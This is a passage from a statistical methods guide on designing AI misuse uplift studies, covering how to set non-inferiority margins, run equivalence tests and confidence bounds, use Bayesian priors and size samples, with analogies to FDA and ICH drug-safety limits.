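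But the choice of f has no obvious basis. One-half, the convention in drug trials, would give a margin of 30 points here, so a model could quadruple novices' success rate from 10% to 40% before it reached the limit. Drug companies have found the fraction hard to justify even in medicine. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that they complained that FDA's 2010 draft guidance defined the clinical margin vaguely and subjectively, and that the final version offered no new definition.

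The gap is also only an estimate. With 20 experts and 40 novices, the 95% interval around 60 points runs from 38 to 82, and a cautious team would set the margin at a tenth of the lower end, or 3.8 points. A developer can also widen its margin by choosing experts who widen the gap. A small rise in the novices' success rate isn't necessarily a small harm, because novices may far outnumber experts. If 100 novices attempt the task for every expert, a 6-point rise among the novices adds six successes, compared with the expert's 0.7.

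### Comparing the margins by the harm they allow

The harm formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the extra successes that a margin permits, N × δ. The table does this for the four methods at 20 attempts a year, assuming that everyone who passes the task could carry out the attack.

| Method | δ in percentage points | Extra successes permitted a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: one extra success in 20 years | 0.25 | 0.05 |
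| Real variation among five baseline groups | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Median answer of five experts | 5 | 1 |
| One-tenth of the gap to experts | 6 | 1.2 |

The assumption is pessimistic. If only one in 50 of those who pass could carry out the attack, the 6-point margin would permit one extra success in about 42 years. Whichever method a team uses, it should publish this calculation with its values for N and c, because readers can argue about one extra attack in 42 years much more easily than about "6 points on a planning task". The calculation also discourages a team from choosing whatever margin it can afford to test and justifying it afterwards.

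### Two limits that drug regulators set

Two regulatory limits are closer to the uplift problem than most medical margins, because they required companies to show that a drug did not cause too much harm.

The first concerns diabetes drugs. By 2008 several studies had suggested that drugs that lower blood sugar might damage the heart. A combined analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43% (FDA, 2018). In July 2008 FDA consulted an advisory committee, and most members thought that ruling out a ratio between 1.2 and 1.4 would be reasonable.

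FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to meet two limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of serious cardiovascular events with the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally need another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. FDA also warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

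The two stages let a drug reach patients on moderate evidence while the company collected more. SUSTAIN-6, a trial run before approval, was to continue until at least 122 patients had a cardiovascular event. SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a drug already on sale, recorded 1,222 events among 16,492 patients. A developer could copy this by setting a wider margin for release to a small group of vetted users and a narrower one for general access. This would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall it after release.

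By 2018 companies had completed eight such trials. None found excess cardiovascular risk, and some found a reduction. FDA withdrew the limits in March 2020. Its replacement draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), asked for minimum amounts of patient exposure, including at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials. FDA's advisers had wanted it to base any demand for further trials on warning signs from each drug, and FDA kept the option of asking for enough events to exclude a meaningful risk. FDA did not conclude that the 1.3 limit had been wrong. The trials also found possible harms outside the original question, including more hospital admissions for heart failure with one drug and more amputations with another.

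The other limit concerns the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover electrically. Some drugs lengthen it, which can lead to a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of heart rhythm. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline for European, Japanese and American regulators, counts a study as negative if the upper confidence bound on the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. The limit is 10 because drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the disturbance, and a bound below 10 gives reasonable assurance that the average effect is no more than about 5.

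Neither limit came from a precise calculation. FDA's guidance gave no derivation of 1.8 or 1.3, and ICH conceded that it is hard to tell whether an effect is too small to matter. The limits were still defensible. FDA's applied directly to heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The QT limit applied to an indirect measure, but doctors had seen what happened to patients on many drugs with known effects on it. Both limits were public before the studies began and were the same for every company. Failing the QT test also had a proportionate consequence, since the drug needed closer heart monitoring in later trials but ICH did not presume it to be dangerous.

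Uplift studies have no equivalent of the medical evidence, because nobody has a series of models with known uplift and known consequences to show, for example, that 5 points of uplift is harmless and 15 is harmful. Uplift studies could still follow the medical procedure, with public limits that apply to every developer and a stated consequence for exceeding them.

### Percentage points or ratios

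A rise from 1% to 3% is an increase of two percentage points, and it is also a tripling. A margin in points and a margin as a ratio can agree at one baseline and disagree badly at others:

| Baseline success rate | Highest rate under a 5-point margin | Highest rate under a 1.5-fold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% (a sixfold rise) | 1.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 40% | 45% | 60% (a 20-point rise) |

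Harm depends on the rise in percentage points, so the margin should be a difference in points if success is as common in the study as in real attacks. But studies usually need an easier task so that some people pass. Suppose the baseline success rate is 20% in the study and 0.1% in real attacks, and the model raises the study's rate to 30%. If the ten-point difference carries over, the real rate becomes 10.1%. If the 1.5-fold ratio carries over, it becomes 0.15%. Choosing between a difference and a ratio therefore requires an assumption about how results transfer from the study to real attacks, which the study can't test.

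A margin in percentage points also becomes looser in relative terms if the baseline turns out lower than planned. A 5-point margin is a 1.5-fold limit at an expected baseline of 10%, but a sixfold limit if only 1% succeed. The team can guard against this by setting both a point margin and a ratio margin and requiring each upper bound to fall below its margin. At a 1% baseline, the 1.5-fold limit is the stricter of the two and allows a rise of only half a point. Ratios are unusable if nobody in the baseline group succeeds, so the team also needs to decide in advance how to handle that case.

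### How small uplifts compound

Real misuse usually takes several steps, and researchers often score each one separately. If an attempt succeeds only when every step does, and the steps are independent, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. A 1.2-fold uplift on each of five steps then multiplies the overall chance by

$$1.2^5 \approx 2.49$$

If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success without the model and 60% with it, the chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%. To keep the overall increase within 1.2-fold, the increase at each step would have to stay within the fifth root of 1.2, about 1.04-fold, which is a rise from 50% to less than 52%.

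Independence may be a poor assumption, because someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next. In the extreme case, the same 50% of participants pass every step without the model and the same 60% pass every step with it, so the overall success rates are also 50% and 60%, a ratio of only 1.2. Without independence, multiplying the steps' success rates still gives the overall rate if each step's rate is measured among people who completed the earlier steps.

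Gupta and colleagues asked graders to rate each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded. One condition for "material" uplift was a rise of at least 10% of a measure's range, which is 10 percentage points for a likelihood from 0 to 100%. Suppose a model raised the likelihood of success from 50% to 59% at each of five stages. No stage would reach the cut-off, but the chance of completing all five would more than double, from 3.1% to 7.1%. Graders also rated the plan's overall likelihood of success, but the same cut-off would miss that four-point rise too. The margin for a single stage should therefore come from a limit on the whole plan, and that limit has to suit a rare outcome.

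### Sizes of effect that AI researchers have used

Few AI researchers have specified numerically how much uplift counts as meaningful, and most of the numbers they have given are not equivalence or non-inferiority margins.

OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 on a task as a level of increased concern and counted how many people reached it. Only a 10 meant the participant got the whole step right, but OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 also deserve concern. It tried other cut-offs and found too few scores of 9 or 10 on most tasks for a useful analysis. The cut-off applies to each person's score, so a margin would also have to specify how large a rise in the share of people scoring 8 or more is acceptable. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew what size of effect would be meaningful.

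Amazon's threshold of 10% of the scale is a difference between groups, so it could serve as a margin. However, Gupta and colleagues used it to detect uplift rather than to exclude it, and also required statistical significance. They present the figure as a definition of practical significance and don't derive it from harm. How strict such a threshold is can decide how a result looks. On OpenAI's scale of 1 to 10, 10% of the range is 0.9 points, and the experts in OpenAI's study gained 0.88, just under that threshold.

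The Amazon-led team based some other cut-offs on past attacks. About 3% of the 387 chemical plots had caused 100 or more casualties, so the team asked whether graders gave the assisted plans at least a 3% chance of doing so. None of the 89 biological plots had caused that many, but four had caused ten or more, so the team used 4% for biological plans. These cut-offs test how good assisted plans are, without subtracting what people could do unaided. They also compare graders' opinions of written plans with the outcomes of real plots, and graders may give plans a higher chance of causing mass casualties than the record of real plots supports.

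In his article for METR, Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, but he doesn't propose it as a threshold. Gupta and colleagues list ratios from Anthropic's trials of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios estimate how much the models helped, so they can't also serve as the margin for judging those estimates.

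### Margins chosen after the data

A team that chooses its margin after seeing the results can make any study pass. In the 40-person example the upper bound was 32 points, so a team that then announced a margin of 33 could claim to have ruled out meaningful uplift. Campbell and Gustafson analyse the extreme case, in which the investigator always sets the margin just outside the confidence interval and so always claims equivalence, whatever the true effect. In their simulations the rate of false claims rose as the margin became more closely correlated with the data.

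They conclude that the margin must be independent of the data, and that fixing it beforehand is one way to ensure this. In a trial of an inhaled insulin, the company had planned only to show superiority and had set no non-inferiority margin. The trial failed to show superiority, but FDA's statistician noted that the upper bound on the difference in a blood-sugar measure was 0.3, below the margin of 0.4 that FDA normally used for insulins, and FDA accepted non-inferiority. The result could not have influenced the standard margin, which existed before the trial, but AI developers have no such standard.

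Some older rules made the margin depend on a trial's own results, so those results helped determine how hard the trial was to pass. For example, the FDA once let antibiotic trials use a margin of 20 percentage points if the more successful drug cured 70 to 79% of patients, and a smaller margin if it cured more.

European regulators have allowed companies to tighten a margin after seeing the data. In an example that Campbell and Gustafson quote, a company plans to show that a ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25 and finds an interval from 0.90 to 1.15. It may claim the narrower range, but a company whose interval runs from 0.75 to 1.20 may not widen its limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson note that investigators could abuse this by always starting with the widest margin they can defend and shrinking it as far as the data allow. A claim made this way is fragile because, if the true uplift equals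 the observed one, a repeat of the study at the same size has only about a 50% chance of producing an upper bound below the first study's. An uplift team that planned a margin of 10 points and found an upper bound of 7 should report both numbers, without presenting 7 as the margin it set out to test.

A margin set before the trial can still be too wide. Campbell and Gustafson cite a review of equivalence and non-inferiority trials in which Le Henanff and colleagues found many reported margins too large to be convincing. They also cite a commentary by Gøtzsche, who thought margins were often far too large to be clinically meaningful. Two trials of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, met a pre-specified margin of two percentage points in the rate of strokes and clots, and some specialists welcomed the drug as a breakthrough. FDA's advisers then judged the margin too generous. If 2% of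 patients on the older drug had such an event, the margin would have allowed twice that rate on ximelagatran. FDA refused approval, partly because of the margin and partly over concern about liver damage. It also rejected a claim of non-inferiority for a heart-valve repair device because the margin was so wide, even though the p-value was highly significant.

With a wide margin, even a tiny study is likely to show "no meaningful uplift". If δ is 30 points and each group has 20 people, a model that gives no uplift would pass about 88% of the time, and a model that doubles the success rate from 10% to 20% would pass about 43% of the time. Both results would be statistically valid because the true increase is below 30 points in each case.

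### Who should choose

A developer gains from a wide margin because its model is more likely to pass and the study can be smaller. Campbell and Gustafson think researchers in general are poorly placed to set their own margins because they want publishable results, and recommend that an independent party set them instead. In medicine, regulators often do this. For psychology, Campbell and Gustafson have proposed that a journal's editors and reviewers judge the margin before the study starts.

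For AI models, the nearest equivalent would be a regulator, a government AI institute or a panel whose members have no stake in the release. The panel needs people who understand the threat, but people accountable to the public should set the tolerance T, because expertise in biology or statistics gives no special authority to decide how many extra attacks are acceptable. The developer can supply facts, such as how long people typically use the model for a task, and leave the choice to others.

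A developer can register a margin before recruiting anyone and still have fitted it to the likely result. By the time it plans an uplift study, it has usually run benchmarks and internal tests and has a fair idea how much the model helps. A panel independent of the developer avoids this problem if it sets the margin without seeing those tests, or sets one margin for all developers before the model exists.

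A panel can also err in the other direction. If its members are alarmed enough, they may choose a margin so small that no feasible study could meet it, which would in effect forbid release without an open decision to do so. This is a reason to require the panel to publish its assumptions about attempts, tolerated harm and the link between the task and a real attack. A developer that thinks the margin is too strict can then say which assumption it disputes, and must do so before it has results that could bias its objection.

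## Running the test: two one-sided tests and upper confidence bounds

In an invented study, graders score a planning task from 0 to 100. Sixty people have the internet and the model, and another 60 have only the internet. The model group averages 41 points and the baseline group 39, so the observed uplift is 2 points. The standard deviation in each group is 15, so a typical score is very roughly 15 points from its group's average. Before recruiting anyone, a panel set the margin δ at 8 points.

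### Two one-sided tests, step by step

TOST needs a lower limit, −λ, as well as the margin. Here the limit is −8 points, so the team would look for faults in the study if it couldn't rule out that the model made people perform worse by 8 points or more. The formulas come from *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists.

1. Calculate the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the observed uplift would vary if the team repeated the study with new people. If *s* is the standard deviation and the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, it is $SE = s\sqrt{1/n_A + 1/n_B}$, or $15\sqrt{1/60 + 1/60} = 2.74$.
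2. For the upper test, calculate how many standard errors the observed uplift *d* is from the margin: $t_U = (d - \delta)/SE = (2 - 8)/2.74 = -2.19$.
3. For the lower test, do the same with the lower limit: $t_L = (d + \lambda)/SE = (2 + 8)/2.74 = 3.65$.
4. Look up the critical value *t\**. If the true uplift were exactly at one of the limits, chance would put the observed uplift more than *t\** standard errors inside that limit only 5% of the time. With 120 people *t\** is 1.66, and it is larger in small studies.
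5. Conclude that uplift lies between the limits only if $t_U \le -t^*$ and $t_L \ge t^*$.

Both tests reject here, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.0002. Researchers usually report only the larger p-value, because if that test rejects, the other does too. The only difference from an ordinary t-test is that the analyst divides the distance between *d* and a limit, instead of *d* itself, by the standard error.

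The standard error in step 1 assumes that scores are equally spread out in both groups. A model that helps some people a lot and others not at all would break this assumption. Welch's version of the test uses $\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}$ instead, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends it as the default. The choice of formula can matter when the groups differ in size. If 40 people had the model, with a standard deviation of 20, and 80 did not, with a standard deviation of 10, the upper confidence bound would be 6.5 points with the ordinary formula and 7.6 with Welch's.

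### Why a 90% interval gives the same answer

The condition $t_U \le -t^*$ is the same as $d + t^* \times SE \le \delta$, and $t_L \ge t^*$ is the same as $d - t^* \times SE \ge -\lambda$. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the whole interval

$$d \pm t^* \times SE = 2 \pm 4.5$$

lies between −λ and δ. Because *t\** leaves 5% outside at each end, this is a 90% confidence interval. It runs from −2.5 to 6.5, which is inside the limits of −8 and 8. As Tomek and colleagues put it, the interval and the tests are a single decision expressed in two ways.

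With a 90% interval, the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%, because the true uplift can't be both above δ and below −λ. If the true uplift is 8 points or more, a false claim requires a false rejection in the upper test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### Using only the upper bound

A misuse claim usually needs only the upper test. Researchers can then conclude that uplift is below δ if

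$$\text{upper confidence bound} = d + t^* \times SE < \delta$$

The bound is 2 + 1.66 × 2.74, or about 6.5 points. The study passes with a margin of 8 but would have failed with a margin of 5, for which the p-value is 0.14.

Lakens suggests the same shortcut for a replication of an experiment on organic food and moral judgement. The original study found that people exposed to organic food judged others more harshly. In the replication, the groups averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, and TOST ruled out differences of more than 0.384 points in either direction. Since the original study claimed an effect in only one direction, one test would have been enough.

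If the uplift study had only 15 people per group and the same average scores, the standard error would double to 5.5 and the upper bound would rise to 11.3, so the study would fail both margins. The superiority test is non-significant at both sizes, with p = 0.47 for 60 people per group and p = 0.72 for 15. A reader who took a high p-value as a sign of safety would find the smaller study more reassuring, even though it can only rule out uplift above 11.3.

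### Choosing between 5% and 2.5%

Tests at 5% and 2.5% are both common, and the names of the bounds are confusing. A test at 5% uses a 95% upper bound, which is the upper end of a 90% interval. A test at 2.5% uses a 97.5% upper bound, which is the upper end of a 95% interval. The bound of 32 points in the 40-person study was a 97.5% bound. In the 60-per-group study, the 97.5% bound is 7.4, still below 8.

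Equivalence tests usually allow a 5% chance of a false claim, and non-inferiority tests allow 2.5%. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods*, collected 224 comparisons from antibiotic non-inferiority trials, and 191 of them used the 2.5% rate. In its 2025 draft, the EMA asks for a 95% confidence interval in equivalence comparisons too, which lowers their rate to 2.5%.

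The choice between a 5% and a 2.5% one-sided error rate sets how often a model exactly at the margin would pass. Over ten independently tested releases, all exactly at the margin, the chance of at least one false pass is 40% at the 5% rate and 22% at the 2.5% rate. The 2.5% rate suits severe misuse better because a false pass is the more dangerous mistake, but it requires more participants.

The team has to choose the significance level before it sees the data. In a study with 400 people per group, an observed uplift of 3 points and the same standard deviation, the 95% upper bound is 4.7 points and the 97.5% bound is 5.1. If the margin were 5 points, the model would pass at the 5% level and fail at the 2.5% level, so a team that chose the level afterwards could pick whichever gave the result it wanted.

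### The possible results

The table compares several versions of the study with a margin of 8 points, testing at 5%.

| People per group | Observed uplift | Superiority test | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | p = 0.47 | −2.5 to 6.5 | Meaningful uplift excluded |
| 60 | 14 | p < 0.001 | 9.5 to 18.5 | Meaningful uplift shown |
| 400 | 3 | p = 0.005 | 1.3 to 4.7 | Uplift real but below the margin |
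| 15 | 2 | p = 0.72 | −7.3 to 11.3 | Inconclusive |
| 60 | 10 | p < 0.001 | 5.5 to 14.5 | Uplift real, inconclusive about the margin |

A result shows meaningful uplift only if the whole interval is above the margin. In the last row, the model seems to help and the best estimate is above 8 points, but the true uplift could be 6. Lakens sorts results by whether they differ from zero and whether they are equivalent to it, which puts the second and last rows in the same category. That is fine for a psychologist who wants to know whether an effect is absent, but someone deciding about a release needs to separate them, because only the second row shows uplift above the margin.

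The study with 400 people per group supports two headlines, "AI model significantly improves planning of attacks" and "AI model gives no meaningful uplift", and either would be misleading on its own.

### After an inconclusive result

An inconclusive result is consistent with both a harmless model and one whose uplift exceeds the margin. If a company treated it as a pass, only a study that showed meaningful uplift could stop a release, and small studies rarely show it. If the margin is 8 points and the true uplift is 12, a study with 15 people per group would fail to show meaningful uplift about 82% of the time, so the model would be released. If a pass instead required an upper confidence bound below 8 points, the same study would pass the model about 1% of the time.

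The cautious option is to act as if uplift might exceed the margin, by keeping safeguards on or restricting access until there is better evidence. The result may still support a different decision. For example, if the company's policy had already set a limit of 12 points for release to a small group of vetted users, an upper bound of 11.3 supports that release because it rules out uplift of 12 points.

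The company can also collect more data, but it can't keep adding people and retesting until the model passes. If a team tests once, doubles the number of participants after a failure and tests everyone again, a model exactly at the margin passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. If the team instead runs a separate second study and accepts a pass in either one, the chance is almost 10%. EMA warns that changing the size of a non-inferiority trial partway through can substantially raise the rate of false claims, even if the people who make the change don't know which group did better. Some statistical methods allow for extra looks at the data, but the team has to build them into the plan.

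Sometimes no affordable study could exclude uplift as large as the margin. For drug trials in this position, the EMA advises admitting that the trial can't demonstrate the claim to the expected standard, and it calls defining "an arbitrary achievable margin" bad practice. By contrast, Lakens proposes that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample gives them enough power to detect. That is a reasonable way to describe what an experiment on attitudes can rule out, but in a release decision, the amount of extra danger the public has to accept would then depend on the research budget.

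### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

The upper bound is worth publishing whether the model passes or fails, because it is the smallest margin at which the model would have passed. The two-sided version is called the least equivalent allowable difference, and Campbell and Gustafson report one statistician's view that it can be more informative than a confidence interval. For the 60-per-group study, the published statement would be "the data exclude uplift of more than 6.5 points at 95% confidence". Readers who disagree with the panel's choice of margin can then see that the model would have passed at 7 points but failed at 5.

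A team can go further and give the p-value for a range of margins:

| Margin in points | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value of the upper test | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

The p-value is always 0.50 when the margin equals the observed uplift, since the data are then equally compatible with a true uplift on either side. The table describes the evidence, but the verdict depends on the margin of 8 that the panel set in advance. EMA treats a conclusion based on the observed bound as a series of tests with smaller and smaller margins, stopping at the last one that succeeds. It warns that this can raise the rate of false claims if the trial also tests secondary outcomes, so the plan should address this risk.

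AI researchers have begun to report null results with an upper bound on the effect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight language models whether someone had altered their internal computation, and measured the chance that an altered run would score higher than an unaltered one. Guessing would give 50%. The models achieved about 50.07%, and an equivalence test put their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Readers can tell from that bound how large an ability the experiment could have missed, which they couldn't have learned from the equally true statement "no significant difference from chance."

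### When the outcome is a count of successes

Many uplift studies count how many people reach a pass mark. The 40-person example used the Wald interval, which estimates its standard error from the observed success rates and works badly when successes are rare. If nobody in either group succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The model would then pass the test at any margin, even with three people per group.

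Wald intervals are also unreliable in less extreme cases. For a single group of 20 people, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 85.1% of the time on average, and almost never when the rate was close to 0 or 1. For a difference between two groups, *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) shows that the Wald interval is too short on average.

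In an uplift study, this error makes false reassurance more likely, because a count that is low by chance reduces both the estimated uplift and the estimated uncertainty. Suppose nobody can do the task with the internet alone, 8% can do it with the model, and the margin is 8 points. With 40 people per group, the Wald method (testing at 5%) passes the model whenever no more than one person in the model group succeeds. With one success, the observed uplift is 2.5 points and the upper bound is 6.6. The model passes about 16% of the time, more than three times the rate the test is supposed to allow.

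To test an uplift of 8 points with a score-based method, the analyst finds the pair of success rates 8 points apart that best fits the data, and calculates how much the counts would vary if those rates were true. An observed rate of zero therefore no longer implies zero uncertainty. The best-known score-based method for two groups is Miettinen and Nurminen's. Newcombe's method combines score intervals for the separate groups, and gives an upper bound of 10.5 points for one success in 40 against none. With his method, the model passes only if nobody succeeds, which happens 3.6% of the time. Agresti and Caffo's simpler method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group and then uses the Wald formula, which gives a bound of 9.0 points for the same data.

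Exact methods avoid the approximation. For each possible uplift, a program takes every pair of true success rates that differ by that amount and calculates the probability of a result at least as reassuring as the observed one. If the highest of these probabilities is below 5%, the data exclude that uplift. In the simpler case of one group, if none of 30 people succeeds, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%, because a group with a true rate of 9.5% would produce no successes 5% of the time. Peer and Azriel (2023), in *Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions*, explain that exact intervals keep to their stated error rate for any sample size and any true success rates, but are often wider. The paper also provides tables of near-optimal intervals for groups smaller than 15. For the three-group designs that avoid choosing a single baseline,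 simulations in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* showed a similar trade-off. The exact method was conservative, while the large-sample approximations led to false claims too often.

The choice of method changes the verdict more often when groups are small and one outcome is rare. Bai and colleagues recalculated the antibiotic trials with five methods, and all five agreed in 211 of the 216 comparisons with a stated margin. In the other five comparisons, the Wald method showed non-inferiority while the Newcombe and Miettinen–Nurminen methods did not. But the typical trial had 182 patients in its smaller group. Among 18 comparisons with at most 100 patients in a group and few treatment failures, the Wald method showed non-inferiority in 17, and those two methods showed it in 14. Uplift studies of difficult tasks will often resemble these 18, because rare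 successes cause the same problem as rare failures.

The reports of 60% of the antibiotic comparisons left out the method used to calculate the confidence interval, and FDA's guidance doesn't prescribe one. An uplift team should name its method in advance, as EMA requires, because otherwise it can try several and keep the one that passes. It should also check that the method keeps to the intended error rate at the upper end of the interval, which is the only end this test uses. Some methods shorten a 95% interval by putting more than 2.5% of the error at one end.

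An exact bound accounts only for chance variation among the cases sampled. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson upper bounds to choose when a biology assistant's safeguards should intervene. It cautions that these bounds are not guarantees about real use, because its test tasks came from fixed benchmarks rather than a sample of what users would ask.

### The Bayesian version

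A p-value of 0.015 means that if uplift were exactly 8 points, there would be a 1.5% chance of data at least this reassuring. It does not mean there is a 1.5% chance that uplift is 8 points or more. To calculate the probability that uplift exceeds the margin, researchers need a prior, a description of how likely each possible uplift was before the study. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior probability. A company could then set a rule such as "release only if the posterior probability that uplift exceeds δ is below 5%".

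The next table shows the probability that uplift exceeds 8 points, given the study's results and each of three priors. The optimist's prior is a bell curve centred on zero uplift with a standard deviation of 3 points. The pessimist's is the same curve centred on 10 points, and the flat prior treats every uplift as equally likely.

| Prior | Before the study | 15 per group, observed uplift 2 | 60 per group, observed uplift 2 | 400 per group, observed uplift 3 |
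|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Flat | undefined | 14% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |
| Pessimist | 75% | 52% | 12% | under 0.01% |

(The calculation treats the standard deviation of scores as known.)

The prior hardly matters with 400 people per group, but it decides the answer with 15. The optimist's prior would meet the 5% rule without any data. A developer who is allowed to choose the prior can therefore pass with a tiny study, which is the problem the reversed null hypothesis was meant to solve. The flat prior gives probabilities almost identical to the p-values of the upper test, so it offers a more natural interpretation but no new information.

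The Bayesian version is useful if people outside the company choose the prior, or if the rule requires the model to pass under a pessimistic prior. It can also use evidence that the ordinary test leaves out, such as the measured uplift of a similar earlier model. If the team reports the posterior under several priors, readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

Some researchers use Bayes factors instead. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another did, and the free software *baymedr* calculates it for superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority designs. The result depends on the prior assumed for the size of the uplift under each hypothesis, but not on a prior probability that the model is harmful.

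Ordinary methods can have this dependence too. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out that the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is identical to a Bayesian bound with a particular prior. The upper bound also matches a Bayesian bound, with a prior that favours high success rates, which is cautious when success means harm.

### When every outcome has to pass

A developer may want to claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift on any of several outcomes, such as scores on five tasks. If the claim requires every outcome to pass, the individual tests don't have to be made stricter. Researchers who run many tests usually do have to make each one stricter, because twenty tests at 5% will produce about one false positive by chance.

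The null hypothesis for the combined claim is that uplift reaches the margin on at least one task. Suppose uplift reaches the margin on the third task. The developer can then make the false claim only if the test on that task wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other four tests to pass as well can only lower that probability. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. TOST is one example, because both of its tests must reject.

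Requiring a model to pass on every outcome lowers the test's power. In a study with 60 people per group and a margin of 8, a model with no uplift passes on a single outcome about 90% of the time. If it has to pass on five, and the results are independent, the chance falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%. In practice, people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, so the true chance would be between 59% and 90%. A developer with a harmless model therefore has a reason to measure fewer outcomes, and reviewers should check that the study plan doesn't leave out the ones where uplift is most likely.

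The exemption doesn't apply if the developer may choose which outcomes count. If uplift were exactly at the margin on five independent tasks, the model would pass at least one test 23% of the time, so a claim based on the best result would be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Researchers who want to claim that the model does give meaningful uplift on at least one task also need a correction, because any of the five tests could give a false positive.

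## How many participants the study needs

Under the reversed null hypothesis, power is the chance of clearing a model that gives no meaningful uplift. A study with 80% power fails to clear such a model one time in five, and the developer then has to delay the release or run another study.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have enough power to show, especially when the sample is small. For an equivalence or non-inferiority test, "80% power" means little unless the report also gives the margin and the true uplift the team assumed.

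### The formulas

Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, give a formula for scores. With two equal groups, and the signs changed so that a high score is the bad outcome, it is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\delta - U)^2}$$

- *n* is the number of people in each group.
- σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group.
- δ is the margin, and *U* is the true uplift the team assumes for planning.
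- α is the one-sided significance level.
- β is the chance of failing to clear the model, so power is 1 − β.
- $z_q$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *q* of the curve below it.

With a 5% test and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. If true uplift is zero and the margin is 0.5 standard deviations, *n* is 2 × 6.18 / 0.5², or about 50 per group. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 310 per group. The median margin for such outcomes in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* was 0.35 standard deviations, which would need about 101 per group.

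For success rates, Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*, provide one formula for a margin in percentage points and another for a margin ρ expressed as a ratio. With equal groups they are

$$n = (z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(\delta - U)^2}$$

$$n = (z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\;\frac{\frac{1-p_A}{p_A} + \frac{1-p_B}{p_B}}{\left(\ln\rho - \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^2}$$

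As before, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the success rates with the model and with the baseline. The logarithm (ln) turns ratios into differences, so doubling and halving are equally far from no change.

The examples use a baseline rate of 6.6%, the rate observed among novices with only the internet in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). All figures assume a one-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power.

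| Outcome and margin | People per group if true uplift is zero | People per group if true uplift is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, 0.5 standard deviations | 50 | 198 |
| Scores, 0.2 standard deviations | 310 | 1,237 |
| 6.6% baseline, 15 points | 34 | 201 |
| 6.6% baseline, 5 points | 305 | 1,429 |
| 6.6% baseline, ratio of 2 | 365 | 1,229 |

(For the ratio margin, "half" means half on the logarithmic scale, a true ratio of 1.41.)

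Tightening the test to a 2.5% significance level and 90% power raises the sample needed for the 5-point margin to 519 people per group. Adding a lower limit at the same distance from zero also raises the number, because both tests have to be significant. The half-standard-deviation study would then need 69 people per group instead of 50.

A non-inferiority study doesn't inherently need more participants than a superiority study. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, point out that detecting an uplift of δ takes essentially the same number of people as excluding an uplift of δ when the true uplift is zero, at the same one-sided error rate. They also argue that δ should be the same in both designs, since in each it means the smallest difference that matters. Non-inferiority studies usually seem to need more participants because their margin is smaller than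 the effect researchers hope to find in a superiority study.

### Checking the small cases

The formulas treat results as if they followed a bell curve. This hardly matters for scores, where an exact calculation for the half-standard-deviation margin gives 51 participants per group instead of 50. The approximation matters much more when successes are rare. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* limits its version of the formula to rates that are not close to 0% or 100%.

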